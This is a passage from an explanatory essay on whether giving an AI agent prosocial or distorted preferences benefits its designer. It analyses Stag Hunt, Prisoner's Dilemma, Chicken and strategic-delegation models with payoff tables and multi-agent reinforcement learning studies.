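Tang and colleagues came nearest to testing this. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, first in matrix Stag Hunts with a penalty of between 5 and 100 for hunting alone. Selfish pairs rarely reached joint hunting, and the larger the penalty, the less often they did. Tang and colleagues then adapted two of the grid games. In their version of Markov Stag Hunt, an agent lost 2 points for meeting the monster alone, while catching it together earned 5 each and an apple earned 2. Pairs of prosocial agents, trained on a shared reward, earned clearly less than pairs trained by the method the paper proposed. Tang and colleagues concluded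 that sharing rewards is not enough in complex games that unfold over many moves. They ran each experiment only three times, but the result fits the weak effect that Peysakhovich and Lerer found in Markov Stag Hunt. If two prosocial agents struggle to discover the best way to hunt, a pair with only one is unlikely to discover it.

The same study shows that a shared reward can favor the joint total over the designer's own payoff. In a version of the online game Agar.io, players are cells that grow by eating smaller cells. Under one set of rules, agents that shared all their reward learned a strategy in which the smaller cell waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it. This strategy serves the pair's total, but the designer of the smaller cell would lose their agent.

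Selfish agents sometimes learn to cooperate without help. Nesterov-Rappoport (2022), in *The Evolution of Trust*, rebuilt the three grid games as public software and trained selfish agents with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the long-run value of each move. The agents learned to wait in Harvest. In Escalation, they made almost no progress for about 15,000 episodes, then quickly learned to keep up long streaks. In Markov Stag Hunt, the pair facing the smaller penalty settled early into collecting plants, with an occasional joint hunt, while the pair facing the larger penalty began to seek out the stag halfway through training. With so few runs, the difference between those two pairs may be due to chance. But the late improvements show that a selfish pair that fails to cooperate partway through training may still learn to.

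The evidence that one prosocial agent helps in deep reinforcement learning still comes mainly from Peysakhovich and Lerer's own simulations. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) write in *The Price of Paranoia* that prosocial methods collapse when a partner behaves noisily, and that agents need "calibrated uncertainty" instead. Their experiments do not test this, because they compare their own method only with ordinary PPO. The partner in their main experiment also draws its strategy at random instead of learning, so a prosocial agent could not have changed the partner's behaviour. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* trains both agents together but does not study prosociality.

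### Noisier rewards

Prosociality also makes learning harder, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge. A reward that includes the partner's payoff varies with events the agent did not cause. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of their own reward-sharing method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, noting that when an agent's actions barely affect the others' rewards, those rewards act as noise and slow its learning.

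A simple case shows how many more trials a prosocial agent needs to detect an action's effect. Suppose that the action affects only the agent's own payoff, and that the two agents' payoffs are independent and have equal variance. At α = 0.5, the agent's utility contains half of the action's effect, so the squared effect is a quarter of what it is for a selfish agent. The variance of the utility is half that of the agent's own payoff. The number of trials needed is proportional to the variance divided by the squared effect, so the equal-weight agent needs twice as many as a selfish one. An agent that weighs everyone equally in a group of five needs five times as many.

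When an agent's action affects its partner, the partner's payoff contains useful information as well as noise. In Markov Stag Hunt, a joint catch rewards both agents at the same moment, so summing their rewards makes the catch easy for the agent to notice. The partner's reward from distant plants contains no information about the agent's own moves.

Noise disrupts learning most near the hunting threshold. Ganguly and colleagues point out that hunting and foraging have the same average payoff there, but the payoff from hunting varies widely. In the running example, a selfish agent at its threshold gets 2 or −1 from hunting and always gets 1 from foraging. A short run of bad luck can then lead it to estimate that hunting is worth less than foraging. Prosociality moves the threshold, but learning is just as uncertain at the new one.

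### Seeing the partner's reward

A prosocial agent's utility includes its partner's payoff, so the agent has to know that payoff to learn. In a simulation, the experimenter supplies it. Outside a simulation, a firm has no obvious reason to report its earnings or objectives to another firm's agent. In a simple matrix game, a designer who knows the payoff table can work out the partner's payoff from the two actions, but a designer sending an agent into an unfamiliar environment has no such table.

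In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) try to avoid using the partner's reward. Their agent first learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. It then applies this model to the other agents' situations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The estimate replaces their true reward, either in the agent's own reward or in the weight that training gives to each of its actions.

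The tests used three games in which individual and group interests conflict, and success was measured mainly by the group's total reward. In the simplest game, which has five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, and any agent at the door then earns 10. Selfish learners earned nothing. The best versions of the new method reached the highest possible total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In a game about cleaning a shared river, agents using estimated rewards again did about as well as agents that saw the true ones. In a game about leaving enough apples to regrow, the best version doubled the selfish learners' total but fell short of agents that saw the true rewards.

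The method suits a symmetric Stag Hunt, since an agent that has foraged knows what foraging is worth to its partner. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate of the partner's payoff doesn't affect the agent's choice, which depends only on how much its own action changes that payoff. The method is riskier when the agents, such as two firms, value the same outcome differently, because an agent could then hunt alone for a benefit that its partner hardly receives.

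The designer would still need detailed information about the partner. During training, each agent in these experiments received the others' observations and actions, which a competing firm might guard as closely as its profits. The experiments show that agents can learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. But every agent had the social preference, so the experiments don't show whether a single agent with that preference, using estimated rewards, can get a selfish partner to cooperate.

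## What happens in games where kindness can be exploited?

When a selfish partner in a Stag Hunt sees the designer's agent reliably hunting stag, it does best to hunt stag too. In many other games, cooperating is not the best response to a cooperator. A selfish partner does best to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and to press ahead in Chicken once the other side gives way. Making one agent prosocial in these games lowers the designer's own payoff, even where it raises the joint total.

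### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The payoffs below are a standard example.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays a selfish agent more, so two selfish agents both defect, and each earns 1.

A prosocial agent weighs what it gives up against what its partner gains. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so the agent cooperates if 3α ≥ 2(1 − α), which means α ≥ 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent loses only 1 by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so α ≥ 0.2 is enough.

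An agent with α of at least 0.4 therefore always cooperates. Its selfish partner still earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so a partner that learns from its own rewards will come to defect. The designer's payoff falls from 1 to 0, while the partner's rises from 1 to 5 and the joint total from 2 to 5.

When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent cooperates with a defector but defects against a cooperator. This is the reverse of conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. It also gives the partner a stronger reason to defect. Against a selfish agent, the partner gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, but against an agent with α = 0.3 it gets 5 by defecting and still 0 by cooperating. The partner therefore defects, and the designer again gets 0.

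When α is below 0.2, the agent defects and the designer keeps its 1 point. No value of α gives the designer more, because the selfish partner always defects and nobody can earn more than 1 point against a defector.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must choose between yielding and going straight.

| | Partner yields | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
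| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A selfish agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. The game has two stable equilibria, and in each, one driver yields and the other goes straight. Two selfish agents that learn in the same way, from evenly spread starting points, are equally likely to reach either one. The designer can then expect 2.5 per round once learning settles, and the joint total is 5.

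If the partner goes straight, even a selfish agent yields. If the partner yields, yielding as well lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the agent does it once α reaches 1/3. Yielding is therefore dominant for an equal-weight agent. Its partner learns to go straight, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the designer gets 1 in every round. The joint total is still 5, so prosociality has only moved payoff from the designer to the partner.

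Smaller weights hurt the designer too. A selfish agent goes straight if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to yield. For a prosocial agent this threshold is (1 + 3α)/2, which is 80% at α = 0.2. Under the belief model used for the Stag Hunt, with evenly spread starting beliefs, the share of starting beliefs certain to lead to the partner yielding drops from 25% to 10%, while the share certain to lead to the designer's agent yielding rises from 25% to 40%. A higher α makes the agent more cooperative, as in the Stag Hunt, but here it means more starting beliefs lead to the equilibrium that is worse for the designer.

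The designer would do best by committing its agent to going straight. A partner that learns would find that yielding earns 1 and crashing earns 0, so it would yield, and the designer would get 4. But the partner's designer may make the same commitment, and then both would get 0. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, because the more one side yields, the less reason the other has to yield.

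### Help that discourages effort

Economists raised this kind of objection to altruism long before anyone trained prosocial agents. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988), Bernheim and Stark argued that altruism often makes people exploitable, which can leave everyone worse off. Altruists may take wasteful steps to discourage exploitation, and may be so reluctant to punish that they can't enforce agreements.

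*A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* describes a two-period model that emphasises the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the prospect of help makes the recipient more likely to need it. Glazer and Kondo (2010) describe one form of the dilemma in which a person who expects an altruist to make up for a low income puts little effort into raising that income, and welfare ends up lower than if nobody were altruistic.

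In an illustrative game, the partner first decides whether to work. The agent sees the decision and then chooses whether to help, which lowers its own payoff by 2.

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent doesn't help** | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent helps** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

A selfish agent never helps, so the partner works and each earns 4. An agent that weights both payoffs equally won't help a partner that has worked, because helping would lower its own payoff by 2 and raise the partner's by only 1. But it will help an idle partner, because that raises the partner's payoff by 5. The partner can therefore earn 4 by working or 5 by idling, so it idles. The designer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the joint total falls from 8 to 7. To exploit the agent, the partner only has to notice that it earns more by idling.

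With the same payoffs, an altruist might take a wasteful precaution. Suppose that before the partner decides, the agent can tie up its resources so that it can't help later, which lowers its own payoff by 0.5. The partner then works, so the agent gets 3.5 and the partner gets 4. The equal-weight agent prefers this to getting 2 while its partner gets 5, because the average payoff is 3.75 instead of 3.5. The designer recovers most of its loss but still earns less than it would with a selfish agent, and the partner earns no more than a selfish agent's partner would. If tying up the resources also lowered the partner's payoff, both would be worse off than if the agent had been selfish.

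The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difficulty with punishment. Suppose two agents agree to cooperate, and each threatens to defect if the other does. If the partner defects and seems likely to continue, an equal-weight agent gets a utility of 1 from defecting and 2.5 from cooperating. It therefore prefers to keep cooperating, and the partner can ignore its threat. A selfish agent's threat is more believable because a selfish agent earns more by defecting against a defector than by cooperating.

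Changing one agent from selfish to equal-weight, with a selfish partner, lowers the designer's payoff in all three games but has a different effect on the joint total in each:

| Game | Designer's payoff | Joint total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 → 0 | 2 → 5 |
| Chicken | 2.5 → 1 | 5 → 5 |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 4 → 2 | 8 → 7 |

### When both agents are altruists

If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have an α of at least 0.4, both cooperate and each earns 3. However, shared altruism doesn't always raise the joint total.

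Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, worked out a condition under which it does. The analysis uses the altruism ratio θ, which is the weight an agent gives its partner's payoff relative to its own:

utility = own payoff + θ × partner's payoff

θ expresses the same idea as the prosociality weight α, with θ = α/(1 − α), so equal weight means θ = 1. Both agents have the same θ, and the game is symmetric. The question is how the joint total changes as θ gradually rises.

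The answer depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. Write u(x, y) for an agent's utility from playing x against a partner playing y. In a two-player game, a strategy y is stable if, for every other strategy x close to it,

½[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ½[u(x, y) − u(y, y)] < 0

In other words, switching from y to x lowers the agent's utility on average if its partner is equally likely to have switched or not. Milchtaich proved that the joint total increases as θ rises if the equilibrium strategy shifts continuously and remains stable. The joint total decreases if the strategy is "definitely unstable", meaning that the inequality is reversed.

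Suppose θ rises from θ₀ to θ₁ ≤ 1, and both agents move from y to a nearby strategy x. Let A be the average effect of an agent's switch on its own payoff, and B the average effect on its partner's payoff.

- Because y was stable at θ₀, the switch was not worth making then: A + θ₀B < 0.
- Because x is stable at θ₁, switching back is not worth it now: A + θ₁B > 0.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second shows that B is positive, so each agent's switch helps its partner. When both agents switch, each one's payoff changes by A + B. By the second inequality, this sum is larger than (1 − θ₁)B, which is at least zero, so both agents earn more. With definitely unstable strategies, every inequality reverses and both earn less.

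In one of Milchtaich's examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that cares about its competitor produces less, whatever the competitor's output. The game has a stable equilibrium with low output and an unstable one with high output. As θ rises slightly from zero, profits increase at the low-output equilibrium and decrease at the high-output one.

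A simplified version shows how concern for a competitor can raise output. Suppose that when one firm produces q, the other's best reply is 2q − 2, so both produce 2 in equilibrium. If concern for the competitor lowers each best reply by 0.1, the new equilibrium solves q = 2q − 2.1, and both firms produce 2.1. With a flatter best reply of 0.5q + 1, the original equilibrium is also 2, but the same change lowers it to 1.8. The first case is unstable because each firm responds to a change in its competitor's output with a larger change of its own.

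Learners are unlikely to stay at an equilibrium like the steep one, which makes the perverse result less worrying for trained agents. But Milchtaich's definition of stability concerns the agents' incentives, not a particular way of learning. Altruism can make everyone worse off even at an equilibrium that is stable under replicator dynamics. The theorem also doesn't justify making a single agent prosocial, since it covers the case where everyone's θ rises together. Milchtaich notes that the model is unsuitable for studying how an individual's attitude to others affects its own success.

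The theorem follows one equilibrium as altruism gradually increases, so it doesn't rule out altruism creating a second, worse equilibrium. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) argues that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have.

For example, suppose two firms share files in an old format and could move to a better one. Each earns 2 if both keep the old format and 3 if both switch. If only one switches, it earns 2.5 and the other, which can no longer read its files, earns 0. Selfish firms both switch, because switching pays more whatever the other does. But if α is above 0.2, a firm won't switch alone, because it would gain only 0.5 while the other would lose 2. Two equal-weight firms can therefore both stay with the old format, for a joint total of 4 instead of 6. If an altruist is paired with a selfish firm, both end up with the new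 format, because the selfish firm switches and the altruist follows.

The same essay argues that even without a coordination problem, total welfare can fall when agents come to care about each other but still care more about themselves. In the Samaritan's dilemma above, if both agents have α = 0.3, the agent cares just enough to help an idle partner, but the partner doesn't care enough to work so that the agent won't have to help. The partner idles and the joint total is 7. If both were selfish, or both weighted the two payoffs equally, the partner would work and the total would be 8.

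### What happened when moral agents met selfish learners

Simulations confirm the prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the results for Chicken are less clear-cut. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired six types of learner in repeated games of 10,000 rounds and ran each pairing 100 times. One type, the Utilitarian agent, received the sum of both players' payoffs as its reward, which gives it the same preferences as α = 0.5.

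In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3 and mutual defection pays each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Selfish pairs learned to defect. Selfish agents paired with a Utilitarian agent ended up exploiting it in all 100 runs. The Utilitarian agent's designer would have earned 1 per round instead of the 2 from a selfish pair, while the joint total rose from 4 to 5.

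In their version of Chicken, which they call the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish partner exploited the prosocial agent in only 56–57% of runs. In the rest, both cooperated. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 2. With a selfish partner, the designer would therefore earn about 2.9 per round from a prosocial agent by the end of training, compared with at least about 3 from a selfish one. So the designer still gains nothing from prosociality, but the loss may be small.

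The loss is that small only because the partner often failed to learn its best reply. Against an agent that always cooperates, the partner could have earned 5 by defecting, but in over 40% of runs it cooperated and earned 4. In the Stag Hunt, selfish partners made the opposite mistake. They would earn 5 by cooperating with a reliable cooperator and 4 by defecting, but they still defected in up to 43% of runs.

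A likely explanation is that both agents begin by choosing at random. Against an agent that chooses at random, cooperating and defecting each earn the selfish partner an average of 3 in both Chicken and the Stag Hunt, so its early experience gives it no reason to favour either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting averages 3 and cooperating only 2, and the selfish partner always learned to defect. A partner that trained for longer might exploit the agent more often in Chicken and cooperate with it more often in the Stag Hunt.

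Another type of agent lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. The rule allowed it to retaliate against defectors, but selfish partners exploited it just as badly, because nothing in its reward made retaliation worthwhile. The only moral type that defended itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma was the one rewarded for equal payoffs. It defected against a selfish partner in every run, which protected its designer's 2 points.

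A moral agent may have more influence in a larger population. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. In their earlier paper, Tennant and colleagues had suggested letting agents choose their partners, since Utilitarian agents get more reward when they play with other cooperators. A designer whose agent must deal with one particular partner doesn't have that option.

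### Unconditional cooperation in a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave similar rewards to a small language model, Gemma 2, while it played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main experiments, its training partner used Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move. They then tested the model in five games, with new names for the actions and a partner that chose at random.

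The model trained on the sum of the payoffs cooperated almost all the time, whatever its partner had just done. It did so even in a game where the agents would have earned a higher total by defecting. Training had apparently taught it to cooperate rather than to maximize the total, perhaps because cooperation was the best way to raise the total in the game it trained on. A designer might therefore end up with a lower payoff because of its agent's kindness, even in games where that kindness doesn't help the partner. The model trained not to betray cooperators mostly defected after its partner had defected, unlike the simpler learner with the same rule.

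How far such habits spread seems to depend on the training game. *Pedagogical Games* found that training on games with numerical payoffs reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%, but only with repeated public goods games, not with reciprocity games between pairs.

### Who earns least in a network

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, studied groups of 5 to 20 agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone takes time to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest (a different game from Peysakhovich and Lerer's), overpicking depletes the apples, and agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from whoever it hits. A network determined whom each agent cared about. In one set of experiments, each agent added all its neighbours'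 rewards to its own, so the agents with the most neighbours were the most prosocial.

In most networks, at least one of these highly connected agents earned the least. The result was most extreme in the star network. In Cleanup, its central agent spent all five runs cleaning and collected essentially no apples. It did worse than the agents in an entirely selfish group of five, which averaged about 3 points each. In Harvest, judging from the figures for the star, the central agent typically received only about 3% of the group's reward, compared with an equal share of 20%. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's star network, by contrast, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly helped the group to hunt. The outer agents there did best by joining in, whereas in Cleanup they could eat the apples while someone else cleaned.

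Another set of experiments comes closer to mixing prosocial and selfish agents. Agents cared only about neighbours with whom they formed a closed triangle, so agents outside any triangle cared only about themselves. These outsiders collected more than the agents in triangles, and in Cleanup they did no cleaning at all. The network changed only the agents' preferences, so the difference comes from whom they cared about. But a caring agent might not have earned more if its designer had made it selfish, because the apples might have stopped growing without its work.

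In Harvest, many of the most connected agents learned to fire at others that were depleting the apples, to their own detriment. Bernheim and Stark's altruists are reluctant to punish because they care about the person they would punish. An agent with several neighbours has a reason to punish one of them if doing so protects the rest, but an agent in a pair has nobody else to protect.

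## How much should the agent care, in general?

A caring agent helped its designer in the Stag Hunt but hurt its designer in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists have a rule for the best direction and size of the distortion in an agent's goals when each side chooses an amount, such as a price or a level of output, instead of one of two actions. The rule comes from work on strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent whose goals differ from one's own in order to change what others do.

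### Hiring someone with other goals

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that extortionists use thugs or sadists to collect their money. An ordinary extortionist gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has already failed, so the victim may doubt that he would do it, but a collector who enjoys violence is easier to believe.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, quotes this passage and applies the idea to companies. Firm B has a market to itself, and firm A is thinking of entering. A will make money only if B doesn't fight. Suppose B earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market peacefully and 1 if it fights. If B's manager cares only about profit, he will share, so A enters and B earns 4. If B's manager hates losing customers, he would fight, so A stays out and B earns 10. B's owners therefore make more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't maximise profit.

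Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gave a kinder version of the argument. Blushing embarrasses a liar, but people have good reason to trust someone they know blushes when lying. In Frank's model, tastes let people bind themselves when they need to commit to something they will later want to get out of. In both examples, the unusual preference benefits the person who has it only because other people know or learn about it.

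Software can bind its user in a similar way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated their decisions to autonomous agents. Delegating seemed to commit participants to a course of action, because they could no longer change it in response to what others did.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, turned strategic delegation into a model of two competing firms. The owners want only profit, but each can pay its manager for a mixture of profit and sales. The managers see each other's contracts and then compete. The best contract depends on how they compete:

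- **Choosing output.** Paying a manager partly for sales makes the manager produce more, because part of the production cost no longer counts. The rival manager expects a lower market price and produces less, which benefits the first owner.
- **Choosing prices.** Each owner wants a manager who charges more than the profit-maximising price, because the rival manager will respond by raising prices too. Owners therefore penalise sales.

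Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) showed in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that people who use learning software have the same incentive. In their setting, each user tells an agent what production costs, and the agents then compete repeatedly. The agents minimise regret, so in the long run each does about as well as it would have done with the best single fixed action. They don't model each other and never try to punish or reward.

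In one example, the market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost truthfully, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one user reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4 and the other agent cuts back to 1/8. The misreporting user's firm then earns 1/32, or about 0.031. A manager in Fershtman and Judd's model would also produce 1/4 if the contract put three-quarters of the weight on profit and a quarter on sales.

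### The rule for a selfish partner

Let x be the agent's action, y the partner's action, U the designer's payoff, and V the partner's payoff. U_x is the rate at which U changes as x rises with y fixed, and U_y and V_x are defined similarly. The partner is selfish and settles on its best reply to x. Let R′ be the rate at which that best reply changes as x rises.

A designer choosing x directly would take the partner's reply into account. A small increase in x changes the designer's payoff by U_x directly and by R′ × U_y through the partner. At the designer's ideal action, these two effects cancel:

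U_x + R′ × U_y = 0

The agent, however, is a reactive learner, so it takes y as given. It maximises U + θV, where θ is the altruism ratio, and stops adjusting x when

U_x + θ × V_x = 0

The agent stops at the designer's ideal action if the second terms match, which gives

θ* = R′ × U_y / V_x

The best θ is therefore the slope of the partner's best reply, multiplied by the effect of the partner's action on the designer's payoff and divided by the effect of the agent's action on the partner's payoff. All three are measured at the actions the two agents end up choosing. With this θ, the agent acts as if it foresaw its partner's reply, even though it has no model of its partner.

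In a symmetric game, U_y and V_x normally have the same sign, so θ* has the same sign as the slope. θ* is positive if the actions are strategic complements, meaning that the partner does more when the agent does more, and negative if they are strategic substitutes. If the partner's best reply doesn't depend on what the agent does, θ* is zero.

When two agents play different roles, their designers may need to distort their incentives in opposite directions. Fershtman and Judd consider a market in which one firm sets its price and the other sets its output. The first firm's owner would pay its manager to overproduce, so that the other firm cuts its output. The second firm's owner might pay its manager to hold output down, to encourage the first firm to keep its price high.

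No distortion can earn the designer more than the Stackelberg outcome, which is what it would get by committing to an action first and letting the partner respond. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that even a player with a dominant action can gain by misreporting to its own agent. This requires that the Stackelberg outcome differ from the ordinary equilibrium and that the player have enough freedom in what to report. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two outcomes are the same, which is why no prosociality weight helped the designer there.

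### A worked example

Bester and Güth introduced a simple game that shows how the rule works. Each agent chooses a number. The designer's payoff is

x(ky + 1 − x)

and the partner's is y(kx + 1 − y). The constant k measures how strongly each action affects the other side. If k = 0.5, x and y could be the prices of two competing products that cost nothing to make. The designer's firm sells 1 − x + 0.5y units, so it sells more when its competitor charges more. If k = −0.5, they could be the outputs of two firms whose products are partial substitutes, and each firm's output pushes down the other's price.

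A selfish agent's best reply is (1 + ky)/2, which has a slope of k/2. When both agents are selfish, each chooses 1/(2 − k). At k = 0.5, each agent chooses 2/3 and earns 0.4444.

To find the designer's ideal action, put the partner's best reply, (1 + kx)/2, into the designer's payoff:

x(1 + k/2) − x²(1 − k²/2)

For k between −1 and 1, this is largest at x = (2 + k)/(4 − 2k²). At k = 0.5, the agent should choose 0.714, to which the partner replies with 0.679. Since U_y = kx and V_x = ky, the rule gives

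θ* = (k/2) × (x/y) = 0.25 × (0.714/0.679) = 0.263

For general k, the formula is θ* = k(2 + k)/(4 + 2k − k²). The table compares several values of θ when the partner is selfish.

| k | Agent's θ | Designer's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (selfish) | 0.4444 | 0.4444 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 (best for designer) | 0.4464 | 0.4605 | 0.907 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 (break-even) | 0.4444 | 0.4768 | 0.921 |
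| 0.5 | 1 (equal weight) | 0.4286 | 0.5102 | 0.939 |
| −0.5 | −0.273 (best for designer) | 0.1607 | 0.1543 | 0.315 |
| −0.5 | 0 (selfish) | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.320 |
| −0.5 | 1 (equal weight) | 0.1429 | 0.1837 | 0.327 |

At k = 0.5, the designer should make its agent care a little about its partner. The agent raises its price, the partner follows, and both firms earn more. But the partner gains about eight times as much as the designer, because it benefits from the agent's higher price without overpricing its own product.

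The best θ for the designer corresponds to a prosociality weight α of only 0.21. The designer's gain disappears once α reaches about 0.34, and an equal-weight agent earns its designer less than a selfish one would. The joint total keeps rising throughout this range.

The designer's best possible gain at k = 0.5 is less than half a percent, but it grows as the two sides become more interdependent. At k = 0.9, θ* is 0.52, and the designer gains about 7% and the partner 33%.

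The joint total leaves out the customers, who pay higher prices when the agents care about each other. Fershtman and Judd let owners reward managers only for their own firm's results, partly because paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit might be illegal as an aid to collusion. Shared ownership can also lead managers to care about competitors' profits. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* describes managers who give weight to other firms' profits because their shareholders have stakes in several competing firms. The paper calls this weight, which is the same as the altruism ratio, the "Edgeworth coefficient of effective sympathy".

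At k = −0.5, the designer does best with a mildly spiteful agent, one that gives up a little of its own payoff to lower its partner's. The agent produces more than a selfish agent would, and the partner cuts back. The designer gains 0.0007, but the partner loses 0.0057, so the joint total falls. An equal-weight agent would raise the total but lower its designer's payoff.

Kolumbus and Nisan's firms sell identical products, which corresponds to k = −1. There θ* is −1, so the ideal agent would maximise the difference between its own firm's profit and its competitor's. *Organizational design* (2010) describes a similar real pay scheme, relative performance evaluation, which compares a manager's results with an external benchmark, typically by putting a negative weight on rivals' profits. Firms may use it for other reasons, such as separating a manager's skill from the state of the market. The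 direct evidence that firms set pay strategically is also weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model in which competition leads firms to reward or penalise managers for sales, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions.

### Why some distortion almost always helps

In the worked example, a selfish agent is best for the designer only when k = 0, where neither side affects the other. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. In almost every smooth game, and for almost every family of distortions, some non-zero amount of the distortion raises a player's actual payoff if the other player has no distortion and can see the first player's. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a small random change to the payoffs would remove the exceptions.

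The proof compares the direct effect of changing the agent's action with the indirect effect of the partner's response. A selfish agent's action already maximises its payoff given what its partner does, and payoff is almost flat near a maximum, so a tiny change in that action barely lowers the payoff. The partner's action isn't chosen to maximise the designer's payoff, so even a small change in it matters. With k = 0.5 and θ = 0.01, the agent raises its action by about 0.0018. This would lower the designer's payoff by about 0.000003 if the partner didn't respond, but the partner's response raises it by about 0.00015, more than 40 times as much.

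The theorem doesn't specify which distortion the designer should choose. When either a little altruism or a little spite helps, the other usually hurts. Heifetz and colleagues also consider agents that overestimate the return on their own actions. In a game like the worked example, this overconfidence helps whether the actions are complements or substitutes. If the agent at k = 0.5 believes its payoff is x(0.5y + 1.089 − x), with 1.089 in place of the true 1, it will choose the same action as an agent with θ = 0.263, and the designer will earn the same 0.4464. At k = −0.5, replacing the 1 with 1.054 has the same effect as the best amount of spite. An overconfident agent also doesn't need to observe its partner's payoff.

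Heifetz and colleagues state the result in evolutionary terms. If more successful types spread through a population, it won't end up with only agents that maximise their actual payoff. They note that the theorem also applies to delegation, so in almost every strategic interaction of this kind, a player gains from hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own.

The proof requires actions that can change gradually. It doesn't apply to games with a few fixed options, or to equilibria at the edge of the available range of actions, where a small distortion may change nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agent still defected when its prosociality weight was below 0.2. In the Stag Hunt, prosociality changes which equilibrium the pair reaches, while in smooth games it shifts the location of a single equilibrium.

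### When both designers choose

So far the partner has been selfish. If its designer can also choose a preference, each designer's best θ depends on the other's θ. Economists usually study this as evolution and look for a stable weight. A weight is stable if an agent with a different weight would earn less in a population where every other agent has the stable one.

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer depends on whether the actions are complements or substitutes. Their original analysis covered altruism, and Bolle and Possajennikov separately extended it to spite in 2000. In the worked example, Possajennikov showed that the only stable weight is

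θ = k/(2 − k)

The rule for one designer leads to the same answer. The best reply of a partner with altruism ratio θ has slope k(1 + θ)/2. In a symmetric equilibrium, x = y, so under the rule θ should equal this slope. Solving θ = k(1 + θ)/2 gives the formula.

| Each side's payoff | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.444 | 0.160 |
| Both at the stable weight | 0.469 (θ = 1/3) | 0.156 (θ = −0.2) |
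| Both at equal weight (θ = 1) | 0.500 | 0.167 |

With complements, both designers gain from being able to choose their agent's weight θ. The stable weight is 1/3, higher than the 0.263 that was best against a selfish partner, because a partner that cares responds more strongly. But the designers don't reach the best joint outcome, which would require θ = 1 for both agents. At that point, either designer could lower its own agent's θ to 0.45 and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.521, while the other's payoff fell to 0.458.

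With substitutes, each designer has a reason to make its agent spiteful, and both designers end up worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms in their model misreport costs strategically, each reports 2/5 and produces 1/5, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50. Fershtman and Judd's owners would reach the same outcome by putting a fifth of the weight on sales. In Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition, however, strategic contracts raise both firms' profits.

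When both designers distort their agents' goals, the kind of distortion matters. If those two firms used spite instead of misreporting, the stable weight would be −1/3, and each would earn 0.023 instead of 0.020. A misreported cost makes an agent produce more but leaves it just as responsive to its competitor's output. Spite also makes the agent less responsive, so the other designer gains less by trying to make it cut production. Against a selfish partner, the kind of distortion doesn't matter, because any distortion that leads to the same action earns the designer the same payoff.

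Delegation also loses its value as the number of competitors grows. Fershtman and Judd proved that managers' incentives approach plain profit maximisation as the number of firms increases. With the same costs and demand as before, the weight on sales falls from 0.2 with two firms to about 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred.

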